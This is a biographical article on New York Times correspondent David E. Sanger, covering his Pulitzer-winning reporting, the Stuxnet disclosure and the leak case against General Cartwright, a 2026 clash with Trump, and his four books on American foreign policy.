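# David E. Sanger: New York Times correspondent and author on national security

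## Career at The New York Times, shared Pulitzer Prizes and teaching

David E. Sanger (born 1960) is an American journalist who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times. He joined the paper in 1982, the year he graduated from Harvard College, and has reported for it from New York, Tokyo and Washington. He has shared three Pulitzer Prizes as a member of reporting teams and has written four books on American foreign policy. Many people outside journalism know him for a 2012 report on Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme.

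National security correspondents cover defence, intelligence, diplomacy and weapons. Governments classify much of this information, and officials who discuss it with reporters may risk their jobs or prosecution, so readers can seldom check the sources and have to rely on the reporter's record. Sanger has a long one. He began as a business and technology reporter, and most of his prominent stories since then concern technology that some government depended on or wanted to break: a rocket booster, a communications satellite, a uranium centrifuge, a political party's email.

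### New York and the Challenger disaster

Sanger studied government at Harvard and worked on the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. In his first years at the Times, he wrote about business and technology from New York and became increasingly interested in how economic and foreign policy overlap. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

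The Times staff won the 1987 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting for its coverage of the aftermath of the Challenger explosion. In its citation, the board credited the staff with finding "serious flaws in the shuttle's design and in the administration of America's space program".

On 1 February Richard Witkin wrote that one of the two solid-fuel boosters had lost power about ten seconds before the explosion, which suggested that flame had burned through its side. On 5 February Sanger reported that Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had disclosed that it had not designed them to fire with propellant colder than 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4°C). The air at Cape Canaveral had been at freezing point at launch, after a night below freezing. Sanger noted, however, that Thiokol's limit applied to the core of the rocket and not to the air around it, and that ground controllers had no gauge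 to tell them how cold the core had become.

Four days later Philip Boffey published the contents of internal NASA documents on the O rings, the rubber seals in the joints between booster segments. Engineers had recorded charred and eroded rings on earlier flights, but the documents did not directly address the effect of cold. Sanger made that connection in an article on 19 February. Allan McDonald, the senior Thiokol engineer at the Kennedy Space Center before the launch, told him by telephone that he had argued with NASA officials for hours against launching in such cold, and had kept arguing after his own superiors overruled him. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the O rings were at about 30 degrees, some 23 degrees colder than on a flight in January 1985.

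McDonald spoke under his own name, while much of Sanger's later work has relied on unnamed sources. Aspen Digital's *David Sanger*, a biography from about 2017, calls Sanger "a leading member" of the Challenger team, and these articles support that description.

### Tokyo

Sanger next spent six years in Tokyo, first as a business and technology correspondent and later as bureau chief. He covered Japan's economic boom, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States in industry, and then the slump. Harvard Kennedy School, where he now teaches, also credits him with many of the first articles on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Georgetown University's *David E. Sanger* and Aspen Digital's biography contain the same sentence almost word for word. All three evidently draw on one text, probably Sanger's own, so they do not independently confirm the claim.

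The length of Sanger's Tokyo posting, six years, is better established than its dates. One published chronology lists him as bureau chief in 1994 and 1995 but also says he started work in Washington in 1994. The university biographies list both posts without dates. If he returned in 1994, his six years in Tokyo would have begun in about 1988, which is consistent with his reporting from the United States during the Challenger inquiry. He would then have been bureau chief toward the end of his stay, and the 1995 date looks like an error.

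### Washington and the satellite exports

In Washington, Sanger became chief economic correspondent and covered the Mexican financial crisis of the mid-1990s and the Asian crisis of 1997. In 1998 he joined a team reporting on satellite exports, an issue of both trade and defence. It was his second team to win a Pulitzer Prize.

According to The Pulitzer Prizes, the 1999 award for national reporting recognised articles on "the corporate sale of American technology to China, with U.S. government approval", despite the risks to national security. The board credited the series with "prompting investigations and significant changes in policy". The series began in April 1998 with an article by Jeff Gerth, written with Raymond Bonner, about the American companies Loral and Hughes. Experts from both companies had helped review the failure of a Chinese rocket that exploded in February 1996 while carrying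 a Loral satellite. A federal grand jury was examining whether they had given China knowledge that would also improve its ballistic missiles. The companies denied wrongdoing. While the inquiry was still open, President Clinton approved another Loral launch in China over the objections of Justice Department officials.

In their article of 17 May 1998, Gerth and Sanger examined an earlier decision about which department should license satellite exports. The State Department kept satellites on the munitions list, an inventory of sensitive military technology, and deferred to the Pentagon's judgement. The Commerce Department also had to weigh American competitiveness and promote exports. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided to leave satellites on the list. One of the main reasons was their encryption equipment, since anyone who broke the code might take control of a satellite.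 Commerce Secretary Ronald Brown appealed to the president, and in March 1996 Clinton moved the licensing to Commerce. The new rules came out on 5 November, the day Clinton won re-election.

The motive for the licensing change was hard to establish. Liu Chao-ying, an executive of a Chinese aerospace company that stood to gain, had allegedly passed money to the Democrats through a fund-raiser in the summer of 1996, and the head of Loral was also a large donor. But Liu's money came after Clinton had announced the change, and Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said on the record that the only reasons for it were competitiveness and simpler bureaucracy. Gerth and Sanger reported both points. Their evidence established the sequence of decisions and the interests involved, but fell far short of proving bribery. In October 1998 Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department.

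Sanger's visible share in this prize was smaller than in the first. Gerth's name is on all ten articles in the winning entry, and Sanger's is on one. The Pulitzer Prizes list the recipient as the staff, "notably Jeff Gerth". Harvard Kennedy School credits Sanger with "central roles" in all three prizes, which seems generous here, although bylines do not record everyone's contribution to a newspaper investigation.

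The series preceded the paper's much-criticised coverage of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory whom the government suspected of spying for China, though the two are easily confused. The last article in the prize entry, from 31 December 1998, reported that a House committee had found a pattern of Chinese theft from American nuclear laboratories. Lucinda Fleeson's *Rush to Judgment* begins its account of the Los Alamos coverage with 6 March 1999, when the Times ran a front-page story by Gerth and James Risen on stolen bomb secrets. That story was not in the prize entry, and Sanger did not write it.

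### The White House, and a change of title

In 1999 the paper made Sanger a senior writer and then White House correspondent, a post he held under Clinton and George W. Bush. In October 2006 he became chief Washington correspondent. During the Bush years he and William J. Broad, a Times science reporter, reported on the spread of nuclear weapons technology, particularly the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment abroad.

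That work was a Pulitzer finalist. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for 2005 lists Broad and Sanger under explanatory reporting, for articles on "the shadowy process of nuclear proliferation". The citation does not mention Khan by name. Sanger was also on a team of finalists for the 2012 prize in international reporting, for coverage of the Japanese tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Some accounts give the year as 2011, but the tsunami struck that March and the Pulitzers honour work from the previous calendar year. His other honours include the 2004 Weintal Prize for diplomatic reporting, for his coverage of Iraq and Korea.

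Sanger is White House and national security correspondent for The New York Times and has worked at the paper for 44 years, according to Harvard Kennedy School in 2026. Some reference works still call him chief Washington correspondent, but Harvard lists that among his past posts. Aspen Digital listed him as national security correspondent in about 2017, and Georgetown University was using his current title by early 2024.

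### The hacking of the Democratic National Committee

The third Pulitzer, in 2017, was for international reporting. The Pulitzer board cited the staff's work on "Vladimir Putin's efforts to project Russia's power abroad" and listed his methods as "assassination, online harassment and the planting of incriminating evidence on opponents". The list does not include hacking, but the entry included an article that Sanger wrote with Eric Lipton and Scott Shane about the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. It was published on 14 December 2016, five weeks after Donald Trump's election.

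The three reporters drew on dozens of interviews and on the committee's internal memos. In September 2015 an FBI agent called to warn the committee that hackers linked to the Russian government had broken into at least one of its computers. The switchboard put him through to the help desk, where Yared Tamene, a technical contractor, took the call and could not tell whether it was a prank. Tamene briefly searched the system, found nothing and for a time did not return the agent's calls. The committee's leaders did not learn of the intrusion for nearly seven months.

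Meanwhile, a second Russian group had started sending Democrats false security warnings that asked for their passwords. One reached John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. A campaign aide who checked the message replied that it was "legitimate", though he said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers obtained about 60,000 emails.

Lipton, Sanger and Shane criticised the American response nearly as harshly as they did the hackers. President Obama had received regular briefings about earlier Russian break-ins at the State Department and the White House, but he neither publicly named Russia nor imposed sanctions, partly because he feared escalation and partly because he wanted Russian cooperation over Syria. The reporters also wrote that every major publication, including the Times, had become "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence" by repeatedly publishing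 stories based on the stolen emails. They did not claim to know whether the hack had decided the election. They called cyberpower "the perfect weapon", which Sanger reused as the title of his 2018 book.

Another article in the entry, Andrew Kramer's story about Russia's recruitment of hackers, drew a complaint. In Global Voices' *Russian Journalists Say One of NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Stories Was Stolen* (2017), the chief editor of Meduza, an independent Russian news site, accuses the Times of taking the story from Meduza's investigations. The accusation did not concern the article by Lipton, Sanger and Shane.

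### Working with officials who will not give their names

Much national security reporting depends on officials who will not let newspapers name them. The reporter and the official normally agree on terms before they talk. On the record, the reporter may quote the official by name. On background, the reporter may quote the official but must attribute the words to a description, such as "a senior administration official". On deep background, the reporter may use the information but attribute it to nobody. Off the record, the reporter may not publish the information but may look for someone else who will confirm it.

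Officials accept such terms for different reasons. Some want to expose a failure, some want to win an argument inside the government, and others are following instructions. A newspaper can help readers allow for these motives by telling them which side of a dispute a source is on. When Gerth obtained an unclassified version of a secret Pentagon report on Hughes in December 1998, he did not name his source but told readers it was a government official who favoured tighter controls on satellites.

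Documents also make reporters less dependent on any one person's memory. For the article on satellite licensing, Gerth and Sanger had internal State and Commerce Department memos, some of them classified, and the White House answered their questions through named officials. For the article on the Democratic committee, Tamene declined to comment, but his memo recorded what he had done and why.

Other evidence in the same article is weaker. An unnamed State Department official recalled "circular meetings" in which everyone agreed that the United States must push back hard at Russia, and then nothing happened. By December 2016 officials had an obvious interest in appearing to have wanted action all along, and a reader cannot tell whether this one had argued for it at the time. More sources do not always settle such a question, because five officials who have read the same intelligence report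 may amount to one source.

### Two interviews with Donald Trump

Presidents and candidates usually talk on the record, but it is hard to get a definite answer from them. In March 2016 Trump, then seeking the Republican nomination, took questions on foreign policy from Sanger and his colleague Maggie Haberman. Sanger suggested that Trump's approach was something like "America First". Trump replied that he was not an isolationist but liked the expression, and his campaign soon made it the core of his foreign policy.

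The phrase "America First" predated Sanger's interview with Trump. Opponents of American entry into the Second World War had organised under it in 1940, and a USA Today column had connected it with Trump about two weeks before the interview. Sanger used it to try to categorise Trump's scattered opinions, and Trump then adopted it as a slogan.

In January 2026, Sanger and other Times reporters interviewed Trump in the Oval Office. When they asked whether anything limited his power to act abroad, Trump said his own morality did.

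### Teaching and ties to the policy world

Sanger is an adjunct lecturer in public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. With Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who served in the Pentagon under Clinton, he teaches a course called "Central Challenges in American National Security, Strategy and the Press".

He also holds fellowships at the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs and at George Washington University. According to George Washington University's *David E. Sanger*, he was the Belfer Center's first senior fellow in the press and national security. He contributes to CNN on national security and belongs to the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum where current and former officials, scholars and journalists discuss foreign policy. He sits on the board of directors of the Council on Foreign Relations, the New York institute that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

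Such ties raise a fair question about Sanger's independence, especially his seat on the Council's board. The Council's members include many people who have run American foreign policy or hope to, and a director, unlike an ordinary member, shares responsibility for the institution. A reporter who teaches, debates and sits on boards with his sources may come to share their sense of which threats are serious and which remedies are reasonable. That seems more likely than Sanger dropping a story to oblige a fellow director. Sources can also come from the university where he teaches. Michael Sulmeyer and Ben Buchanan, two of the experts in the article on the Democratic committee, were then at Harvard's Cyber Security Project.

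Sanger's prize-winning work is evidence against the charge that he defers to officials. The articles that won the three Pulitzers reflected badly on Reagan's space agency, Clinton's export policy and Obama's handling of Russia, and a reporter concerned mainly with keeping his access would have had good reason to leave them to someone else. They are weaker evidence against the charge that he shares officials' assumptions, because the criticism in both the satellite and hacking articles was that Washington had done too little to guard against a rival. The satellite article includes the opposing case, with a Commerce Department official and the head of a Chinese company's American subsidiary both arguing for looser rules, but the hacking article includes little beyond the White House's reasons for holding back.

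## The Stuxnet disclosure and disputes over publishing secrets

On 1 June 2012 The New York Times ran a front-page article by Sanger, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, about a secret American programme to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with computer code. Sanger reported that President Obama had stepped up the attacks from his first months in office and had let them continue even after the code escaped onto the internet. He adapted the article from his book *Confront and Conceal*, which came out four days later. A criminal investigation into who had given him classified information began within days of the article and ended more than four years later with a general's guilty plea.

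### How the worm damaged the centrifuges

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at supersonic speed to concentrate the form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium can be enriched lightly for power reactors or highly for bombs. Centrifuges are delicate, and Iran's P-1 model, which it had bought from A.Q. Khan, was old and unreliable.

The plant's computers had no connection to the internet, a protection called an air gap. According to Sanger, the Americans first got a small program called a beacon into the machines that controlled the centrifuges. It mapped how the controllers worked and sent the map to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA and Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit, then wrote the worm, a program that copies itself between computers. American laboratories tested it on P-1 centrifuges that Libya had given up in 2003. Late in George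 W. Bush's presidency, officials spread the rubble of one centrifuge across a table in the White House Situation Room.

Spies and unwitting workers carried the first versions into Natanz, some on thumb drives. The worm recorded the plant's normal readings for weeks. Then it sped the centrifuges up or slowed them down so suddenly that they broke, while it played the recorded readings back to the control room. No two attacks were exactly alike, so the Iranians blamed bad parts or bad engineers. When a few centrifuges failed, the operators shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause. The Iranians also fired staff. At one point they posted people in the plant to report by radio what they saw, because they no longer trusted their instruments.

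### What was new in the article

The worm was already publicly known by 2012. Security researchers had found it in the summer of 2010, named it Stuxnet and analyzed its code, but they could not determine from the code who had written it. Iran publicly blamed the United States and Israel. In January 2011 Sanger and two colleagues reported in the Times that the worm was probably a joint operation by the two countries.

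Sanger's article added the programme's name (Olympic Games), its history from 2006 onward, and the reasons for the partnership with Israel. Israel's Unit 8200 had technical skill and good intelligence about Natanz. American officials also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant, and thought the Israelis would believe in the alternative only if they took part in every stage.

The most striking new material was about the White House. In the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to tell Obama and Vice President Biden that the worm had got out. They said an error in a new version had let it spread to an engineer's laptop, and from there to the internet. Biden blamed the Israelis, though Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had made the error. Obama asked whether to shut the programme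 down. His advisers did not know how much Iran had learned from the code but had evidence that the worm was still causing damage, and he told them to carry on. Within weeks another version disabled nearly 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 centrifuges then running.

It is less clear how much the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program. The administration that ran them estimated internally that they had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but Sanger also reported the doubts of experts who pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered.

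The account of the escape is also open to question. In *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*, a 2012 broadcast of the radio programme Fresh Air, Sanger said the Times had at first got the story backwards by supposing that someone had released the worm outside Natanz in the hope that it would find its way in. But each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and in 2011 the security company Symantec used those records to trace its samples to five organisations in Iran. Kaspersky Lab, another security company, identified them in 2014 as Iranian industrial firms. That evidence fits the Times's first version better than an escape from Natanz. Officials may have accurately told Sanger what they told the president but been wrong about how the worm spread.

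Reporting by Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick of The Washington Post supported his main finding. At almost the same time, and also citing officials, they wrote that American and Israeli experts had built the worm and that Obama had secretly ordered its use. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) carried the openings of both articles side by side on 3 June.

### Reporting the story and showing it to the government

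Sanger based the article on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials and outside experts, none of whom would let him use their names. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2012), he objected to the word "leaks", saying nobody had ever called him and handed over a secret file. He said he worked from the bottom up and had "basically" the entire story by the time he approached the government, and that officials then usually tried to take things out of it.

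In his book's acknowledgements, Sanger thanked Ben Rhodes, the deputy national security adviser, for arranging interviews throughout the White House staff, and said almost every senior member of the president's national security team had sat down with him. The interviews were for a book on all of Obama's foreign policy, not just Olympic Games. When Columbia Journalism Review asked whether this amounted to sophisticated image-building, Sanger agreed. He said every White House wants its president to look strong, but the facts a reporter gathers along the way may still be right.

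Before publication, Sanger told officials what he had and asked which details might endanger lives or operations. He told Fresh Air that he felt free to publish history and anything the Iranians had already worked out, but would hold back specifics that could affect current operations. Most of the officials' requests concerned technical details. In the PBS interview *Congress Eyes Crackdown Over Leaks About Secret Programs*, he said he had deleted everything the government asked him to.

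Emails that the CIA (2016) later released show these dealings in more detail. On 30 March 2012 Sanger faxed the agency typeset pages on "the issues Mr. Morell was concerned with" and asked for a reply within days. Morell wanted to see how the parts fitted together. Sanger answered on 2 April that there was "great resistance" to handing over the chapter, but offered to bring the proofs and go through them with Morell in person.

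This seems to conflict with what Sanger said three months later, when Columbia Journalism Review asked whether Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, or other sources had read a draft and he answered "No". He may have meant that he let nobody read the book as a source, and that checking pages for security risks was a different matter. Even so, a reader of the interview would not have guessed that the CIA's deputy director had seen typeset pages. The emails show Sanger trying to keep control of the text and contain no evidence that the agency dictated it.

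### The case against General Cartwright

The first complaints were political. Senator John McCain said one could conclude that the disclosures were meant to help Obama win re-election. The White House press secretary called that suggestion "grossly irresponsible". Attorney General Eric Holder assigned two federal prosecutors to find the sources. One of them, Rod Rosenstein, eventually brought the case against Cartwright, who had retired in 2011. As head of the military's Strategic Command, Cartwright had helped present the idea for the worm to Bush.

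The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2017) describes how the investigation reached Cartwright. A judge approved a search of his personal email, which showed that he and Sanger had arranged to meet. They met in January and March 2012. On 2 November 2012 FBI agents showed Cartwright 37 passages from Sanger's book, and he denied being the source of any of them. He also denied discussing a certain country with Newsweek reporter Daniel Klaidman. When the agents produced his emails, he lost consciousness and went to hospital. Three days later he came back and marked up the passages with highlighters: yellow for information he had provided, green for written text Sanger had shown him and he had confirmed, and blue for points Sanger had raised aloud and he might have confirmed.

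The case then stalled. In March 2015, Common Dreams' *Prosecution Against Alleged Stuxnet Leaker Reportedly Stalls Over US Foreign Policy Considerations* (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that Israel might oppose a prosecution that brought the operation into open court. Neither the United States nor Israel had acknowledged the sabotage.

Cartwright pleaded guilty on 17 October 2016 to a single charge of making false statements to federal investigators (Rosenstein, Wise and Cannon, 2016, *Information*). He was not convicted of leaking, but in the plea agreement (Wise, 2016) he admitted that he had "provided and confirmed" top secret information to Sanger, and the government promised not to prosecute him for doing so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty* quotes Rosenstein as saying that people who promise to keep secrets "must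 be held accountable when they willfully violate that trust".

Sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months in prison for Cartwright, and prosecutors asked for 24 months. His lawyers asked for probation and 600 hours of community service, arguing in *Sentencing Memorandum on Behalf of James E. Cartwright* (Craig, Sloan and Gants, 2017) that he had talked to the reporters to protect secrets rather than reveal them. Editors and officials often hold such conversations. Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of The Washington Post, told the court that his paper had withheld the names of some countries with secret CIA prisons after meetings with officials up to and including President Bush.

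Sanger wrote to the judge on Cartwright's behalf. He said he had already written much of the book when the White House advised him to see Cartwright, and that the general's warnings "weighed heavily" in decisions about what to leave out. The prosecutors countered that serving officials with authority hold these talks, whereas Cartwright was retired and had not asked permission or told anyone in government afterwards. He had not offered this explanation in either FBI interview. They thought it more likely that he wanted flattering coverage.

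Each side's account has a weak point. Cartwright's lawyers could not explain away the yellow passages, which he had marked as containing information he supplied. The prosecutors wrote that they had only his word that the reporters already held classified information. Yet the green passages were text that Sanger brought to him, and Sanger wrote in his letter that he had a detailed understanding of events before he and Cartwright spoke. The prosecutors also said they had found no evidence that any other official disclosed classified information to either reporter. That is hard to believe of an article that quotes several participants in a highly classified programme. The journalist Shane Harris, quoted in emptywheel's *When Reporters Discover Selective Leak Targeting* (2016), asked why Cartwright was the only person charged when he was clearly not the only source.

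No judge settled the question, because Obama pardoned Cartwright on 17 January 2017, three days before leaving office, as CBS News' *Obama pardons retired Gen. James Cartwright for lying during leak probe* reported. The court had moved sentencing from that day to 31 January. The Intercept's *Obama's Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (2017) argued that the pardon could undermine later leak cases.

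### Harm to security and the public's need to know

Senator Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in June 2012 that the disclosures were harmful. She said it was serious if other countries would not work with the United States "because they can't trust us to keep a secret". Her Republican colleague Saxby Chambliss said the disclosures had put lives in danger. The columnist Peggy Noonan found something childish in the pleasure people took in telling secrets, and complained that Americans behaved as if nobody abroad were listening.

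Sanger replied that the Iranians learned of the attack in 2010 from the worm, not from him. This is a good answer to the charge that he tipped them off, but the article may still have confirmed something they only suspected. He told Fresh Air that the Iranians had probably suspected Obama's personal role without knowing of it. His article also reported Obama's fear that any American acknowledgement of cyberweapons would let other countries justify attacks of their own, and its detailed account from inside the Situation Room came close to such an acknowledgement. The public record does not identify an operation that failed or a person who came to harm because of the article, though prosecutors put their description of what Cartwright had disclosed in a classified addendum.

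The argument for publication begins with the fact that cyberweapons were new. Sanger told PBS that the country had taken about 20 years to work out rules for nuclear weapons and was now at the same early stage with cyberweapons, but without a public debate. The United States had used code to destroy another country's equipment in peacetime, even though it depended on computers more than almost any other country and so had the most to lose if others did the same. Citizens could not discuss whether that was wise while their government refused to admit it.

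The International Committee of the Red Cross includes the article in a casebook on the law of war, as a teaching case prepared by D'Ascanio (2015). Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* (2016), in which Sanger appears, covers Stuxnet and a larger plan, Nitro Zeus, to attack Iran's air defences, communications and power grid if war broke out. In the film, Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, complains that the government classifies far too much about such operations. The public interest was strongest in disclosing that the weapon was American and that two presidents had approved its use, since voters needed these facts to judge the policy. It was weaker for the code name and the scenes from meetings, though these details helped persuade readers that the account was true.

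### "Treason" aboard Air Force One

Sanger was reporting on Iran again in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with it. On 15 May, during a ceasefire, Donald Trump talked to reporters on Air Force One on his way home from China. Sanger asked him what use there would be in repeating the bombing, saying that 38 days of it had not produced the political changes Trump wanted in Iran. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) does not name the questioners, but Columbia Journalism Review's *The Uses of 'Treason'* (2026) identifies Sanger as the one who asked this.

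Trump answered that he had won "a total military victory". He said American forces had knocked out Iran's navy, air force, anti-aircraft weapons and radar, and had killed its leaders and many of their replacements. He called Sanger "a fake guy" who should be ashamed of writing what his editors told him to. Trump called the reporting "sort of treasonous" and, a moment later, treason, complaining that the Times wrote as if Iran were doing well militarily.

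Sanger had asked about political results, but most of Trump's reply did not address them. A country can lose its navy without changing its government or its policies. The deaths of Iran's leaders were more relevant, but Trump did not say what had changed as a result. Later in the conversation he also qualified the victory, telling Sanger that the military work was perhaps 70 or 75 per cent finished and that American forces would go back and complete it.

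Sanger did not respond to the accusation on the plane, according to Mediaite's *NY Times Hits Back Hard at Trump Accusing Its Reporter of 'Treason'*. Times spokesman Charlie Stadtlander answered within hours that "reporting isn't treason" and that a reporter's job includes making clear when officials' claims and reality "don't line up". Sanger reposted the statement. Asking a president about his strategy does not meet the Constitution's definition of treason, which is levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort".

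In July the Justice Department subpoenaed five Times journalists to testify before a grand jury, and a judge postponed their appearance until he could hear the paper's challenge. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the subpoenas concerned articles about the security of an aircraft that Qatar had given to Trump, not the coverage of Iran.

In 2012 the government complained that Sanger had published true information that it was entitled to keep secret. Cartwright had signed agreements to protect such information, so prosecutors had a law to apply, and they had emails to prove that he had lied about it. In 2026, by contrast, Trump complained that the Times was wrong about how the war had gone. No court could try that question, but Trump could have answered it himself by saying what political change the bombing had achieved.

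## The four books, from The Inheritance to New Cold Wars

Sanger has written four books on American power, the second of which led to Cartwright's prosecution. He wrote three of them at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, according to the center's *Navigating Geopolitical Tensions*. One book is about what a president left behind, another is about what a president did in office, a third is about cyber conflict, and the latest covers thirty years of policy toward Russia and China.

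### The Inheritance (2009)

*The Inheritance* came out in January 2009, just before Barack Obama took office. Sanger argued that much of the damage from the Iraq war lay outside Iraq. The war had killed many people and cost about $800 billion, and it had also taken up the attention of the president and his advisers while more dangerous problems grew. According to Voice of America, he called Iraq the "Great Distraction".

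The Wilson Center's *Book Launch—The Inheritance* summarises the damage he found. The United States shifted forces from Afghanistan to Iraq before Afghanistan was stable, and the Taliban regrouped. In 2002 and 2003 an agreement that had frozen North Korea's nuclear complex collapsed, and the North obtained enough plutonium for a test and a small arsenal. China, which Sanger considered the war's real winner, expanded its influence in Asia.

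Distraction by the war in Iraq explains some of this better than the rest. The Brooklyn Rail's *Picking Up the Pieces, Sanger's The Inheritance* (2009) recounts that Christopher Hill, who negotiated with the North Koreans, had orders not to smile, shake hands or join in toasts with them. Resistance to direct talks came mainly from Vice President Cheney's office. It was a deliberate policy, and Cheney might well have pressed for it without the war. In *Warren I. Cohen on Obama's Foreign Policy Challenges*, the historian Warren Cohen thought Sanger's most striking insight was that Bush, who called himself "the Decider", had let the two sides of his administration work against each other until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

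While reporting on Pakistan, Sanger went to see General Khalid Kidwai, who was responsible for securing the country's nuclear weapons. Kidwai took him through slides and diagrams and told him that Pakistan's safeguards met international standards. Sanger then asked military and nuclear experts in Washington about the weapons' security. They told him, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Be Afraid*, that in a real crisis probably nobody could assure an American president that he knew where all the weapons were.

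He raised the same worry in a scene from the 2008 campaign, which VPM's *Excerpt* (2009) reproduces. Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, briefed Obama for ninety minutes at the FBI's Chicago offices, in a room secured against electronic eavesdropping. McConnell's reports described militants who saw a chance to overthrow the government of a nuclear-armed state. He had concluded months earlier that Pakistan was helping the Taliban as a matter of government policy, yet Washington kept paying Pakistan's army billions of dollars for counterterrorism. McConnell spoke to Sanger on the record about how he had chosen the topics. The experts who doubted Kidwai were anonymous, and they described a gap in American knowledge, not a missing weapon.

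Reviewers disagreed about the book's tone. The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer found it dispassionate. Gary Bass, a Princeton political scientist quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Obama's Daunting International Agenda* (2009), thought Sanger had dropped a daily reporter's detachment to write a "withering indictment" of Bush. Bass also thought the indictment was too hawkish for conservatives to dismiss easily. Cohen considered Sanger well informed but not an analyst of the first rank, and he found mistakes on East Asia, including a claim that Jimmy Carter visited Kim Il Sung in 2004, ten years after Kim's death.

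### Confront and Conceal (2012)

Three years later Sanger examined what Obama had done with this inheritance. Interviewed by David Rothkopf (2012) in *The Obama Paradox*, he said Obama would act alone against a direct threat and violate another country's sovereignty if he had to, as he did with drone strikes in Pakistan, the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and the Olympic Games sabotage. Where American interests were more remote, as in Libya and Syria, Obama wanted other countries to lead and to pay.

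Officials called the first part of this a "light footprint", and one of its attractions was its lower cost. Sanger told Fresh Air that Obama had asked his budget director to price the army's plan for ten years of counterinsurgency in Afghanistan, and the estimate was about a trillion dollars. Obama sent more troops but insisted that they start leaving after 18 months. A White House committee that called itself "Afghan Good Enough" then met on weekends to decide which American projects there could be dropped or handed to someone else.

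Sanger was equally interested in where the approach failed. Drones could kill militants but not stabilize a country. When Pakistan's elected parliament voted to ban the strikes, the United States continued them, which undercut the civilians it said it wanted in charge. Micah Zenko, in *You Might Have Missed*, collected passages in which officials voiced doubts. One thought the government "overdependent" on drones, and another warned that a tactical weapon can begin to define a strategy. Air power had worked against Libyan forces in open desert, but the fighting in Syria was in crowded cities. Sanger told Rothkopf that the light footprint had given Obama time and space but no solutions. He also thought the Taliban would probably regain much of Afghanistan once the Americans left, and they took Kabul in August 2021.

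The first chapter of *Confront and Conceal* (Sanger, 2012) describes a secret meeting in Abu Dhabi in October 2011. According to Sanger, Tom Donilon and two colleagues drove in unmarked vans to a town house to see General Ashfaq Kayani, the head of Pakistan's army. Weeks earlier, a car bomb in Afghanistan had injured 77 Americans, and the United States blamed the Haqqani network, a militant group based in Pakistan. During the five-and-a-half-hour meeting, Donilon told Kayani that either Pakistan would deal with the Haqqanis or the Americans would. If seventy people had died, he said, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". Kayani demanded that the United States never repeat anything like the bin Laden raid, and the Americans said nothing.

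Sanger must have reconstructed this from people who were there, and he quotes one of them anonymously. He fairly presents Kayani's argument that the Americans were arming a large Afghan force that might one day collapse and turn on Pakistan's allies. But he also writes of Kayani that the visit "stroked his ego", which sounds like the Americans' judgement and which readers cannot check.

Thomas Ricks, a journalist who specialises in the American military, reviewed the book for the Times in *Covert Wars, Waged Virally* (2012), which CNAS also published. He thought the Olympic Games chapter alone was worth the price, and found the rest "solid but rather dutiful". He also thought Sanger misjudged the army, since many officers shared Obama's view that invading Iraq had been a mistake. In *Confront and Conceal* (2012), a review for the website E-International Relations, Andrew Gawthorpe argued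 that Obama had a set of cheap tools but not a strategy. Sanger had come close to saying so himself, but Gawthorpe faulted him for leaving out the domestic priorities that competed for the president's attention and money.

### The Perfect Weapon (2018)

*The Perfect Weapon* expanded the Olympic Games chapter into a book about every major cyber power. Sanger argues that cyberattacks have become the main way for states to hurt one another short of war. He gave his reasons in a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *The Perfect Weapon* (2019). Cyberweapons cost little, the victim may take months to trace them, and attackers can adjust the damage to achieve something without provoking a military response. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he compared a nuclear weapon to an on/off switch and a cyberweapon to a thermostat. Russia, for example, cut off electricity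 in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, too briefly to cripple the country but long enough to make Ukrainians doubt that their government could keep the power on.

The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is his best case. Sony had made *The Interview*, a comedy about two journalists who try to assassinate Kim Jong-un. North Korea first wrote to the UN secretary-general, asking him to stop the film. When that failed, its hackers got into Sony's network and spent months mapping how the accounts, production systems and film archive were connected. They also stole emails and released some of them. Just before Thanksgiving, employees switched on their computers and saw a picture of their boss's severed head, with a long list of grievances. While they read it, a program erased their hard drives. Sanger told the Carnegie Council audience that about 70 per cent of Sony's computer systems were gone within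 minutes, and that the company had to get old cheque-printing machines out of the basement to pay its staff.

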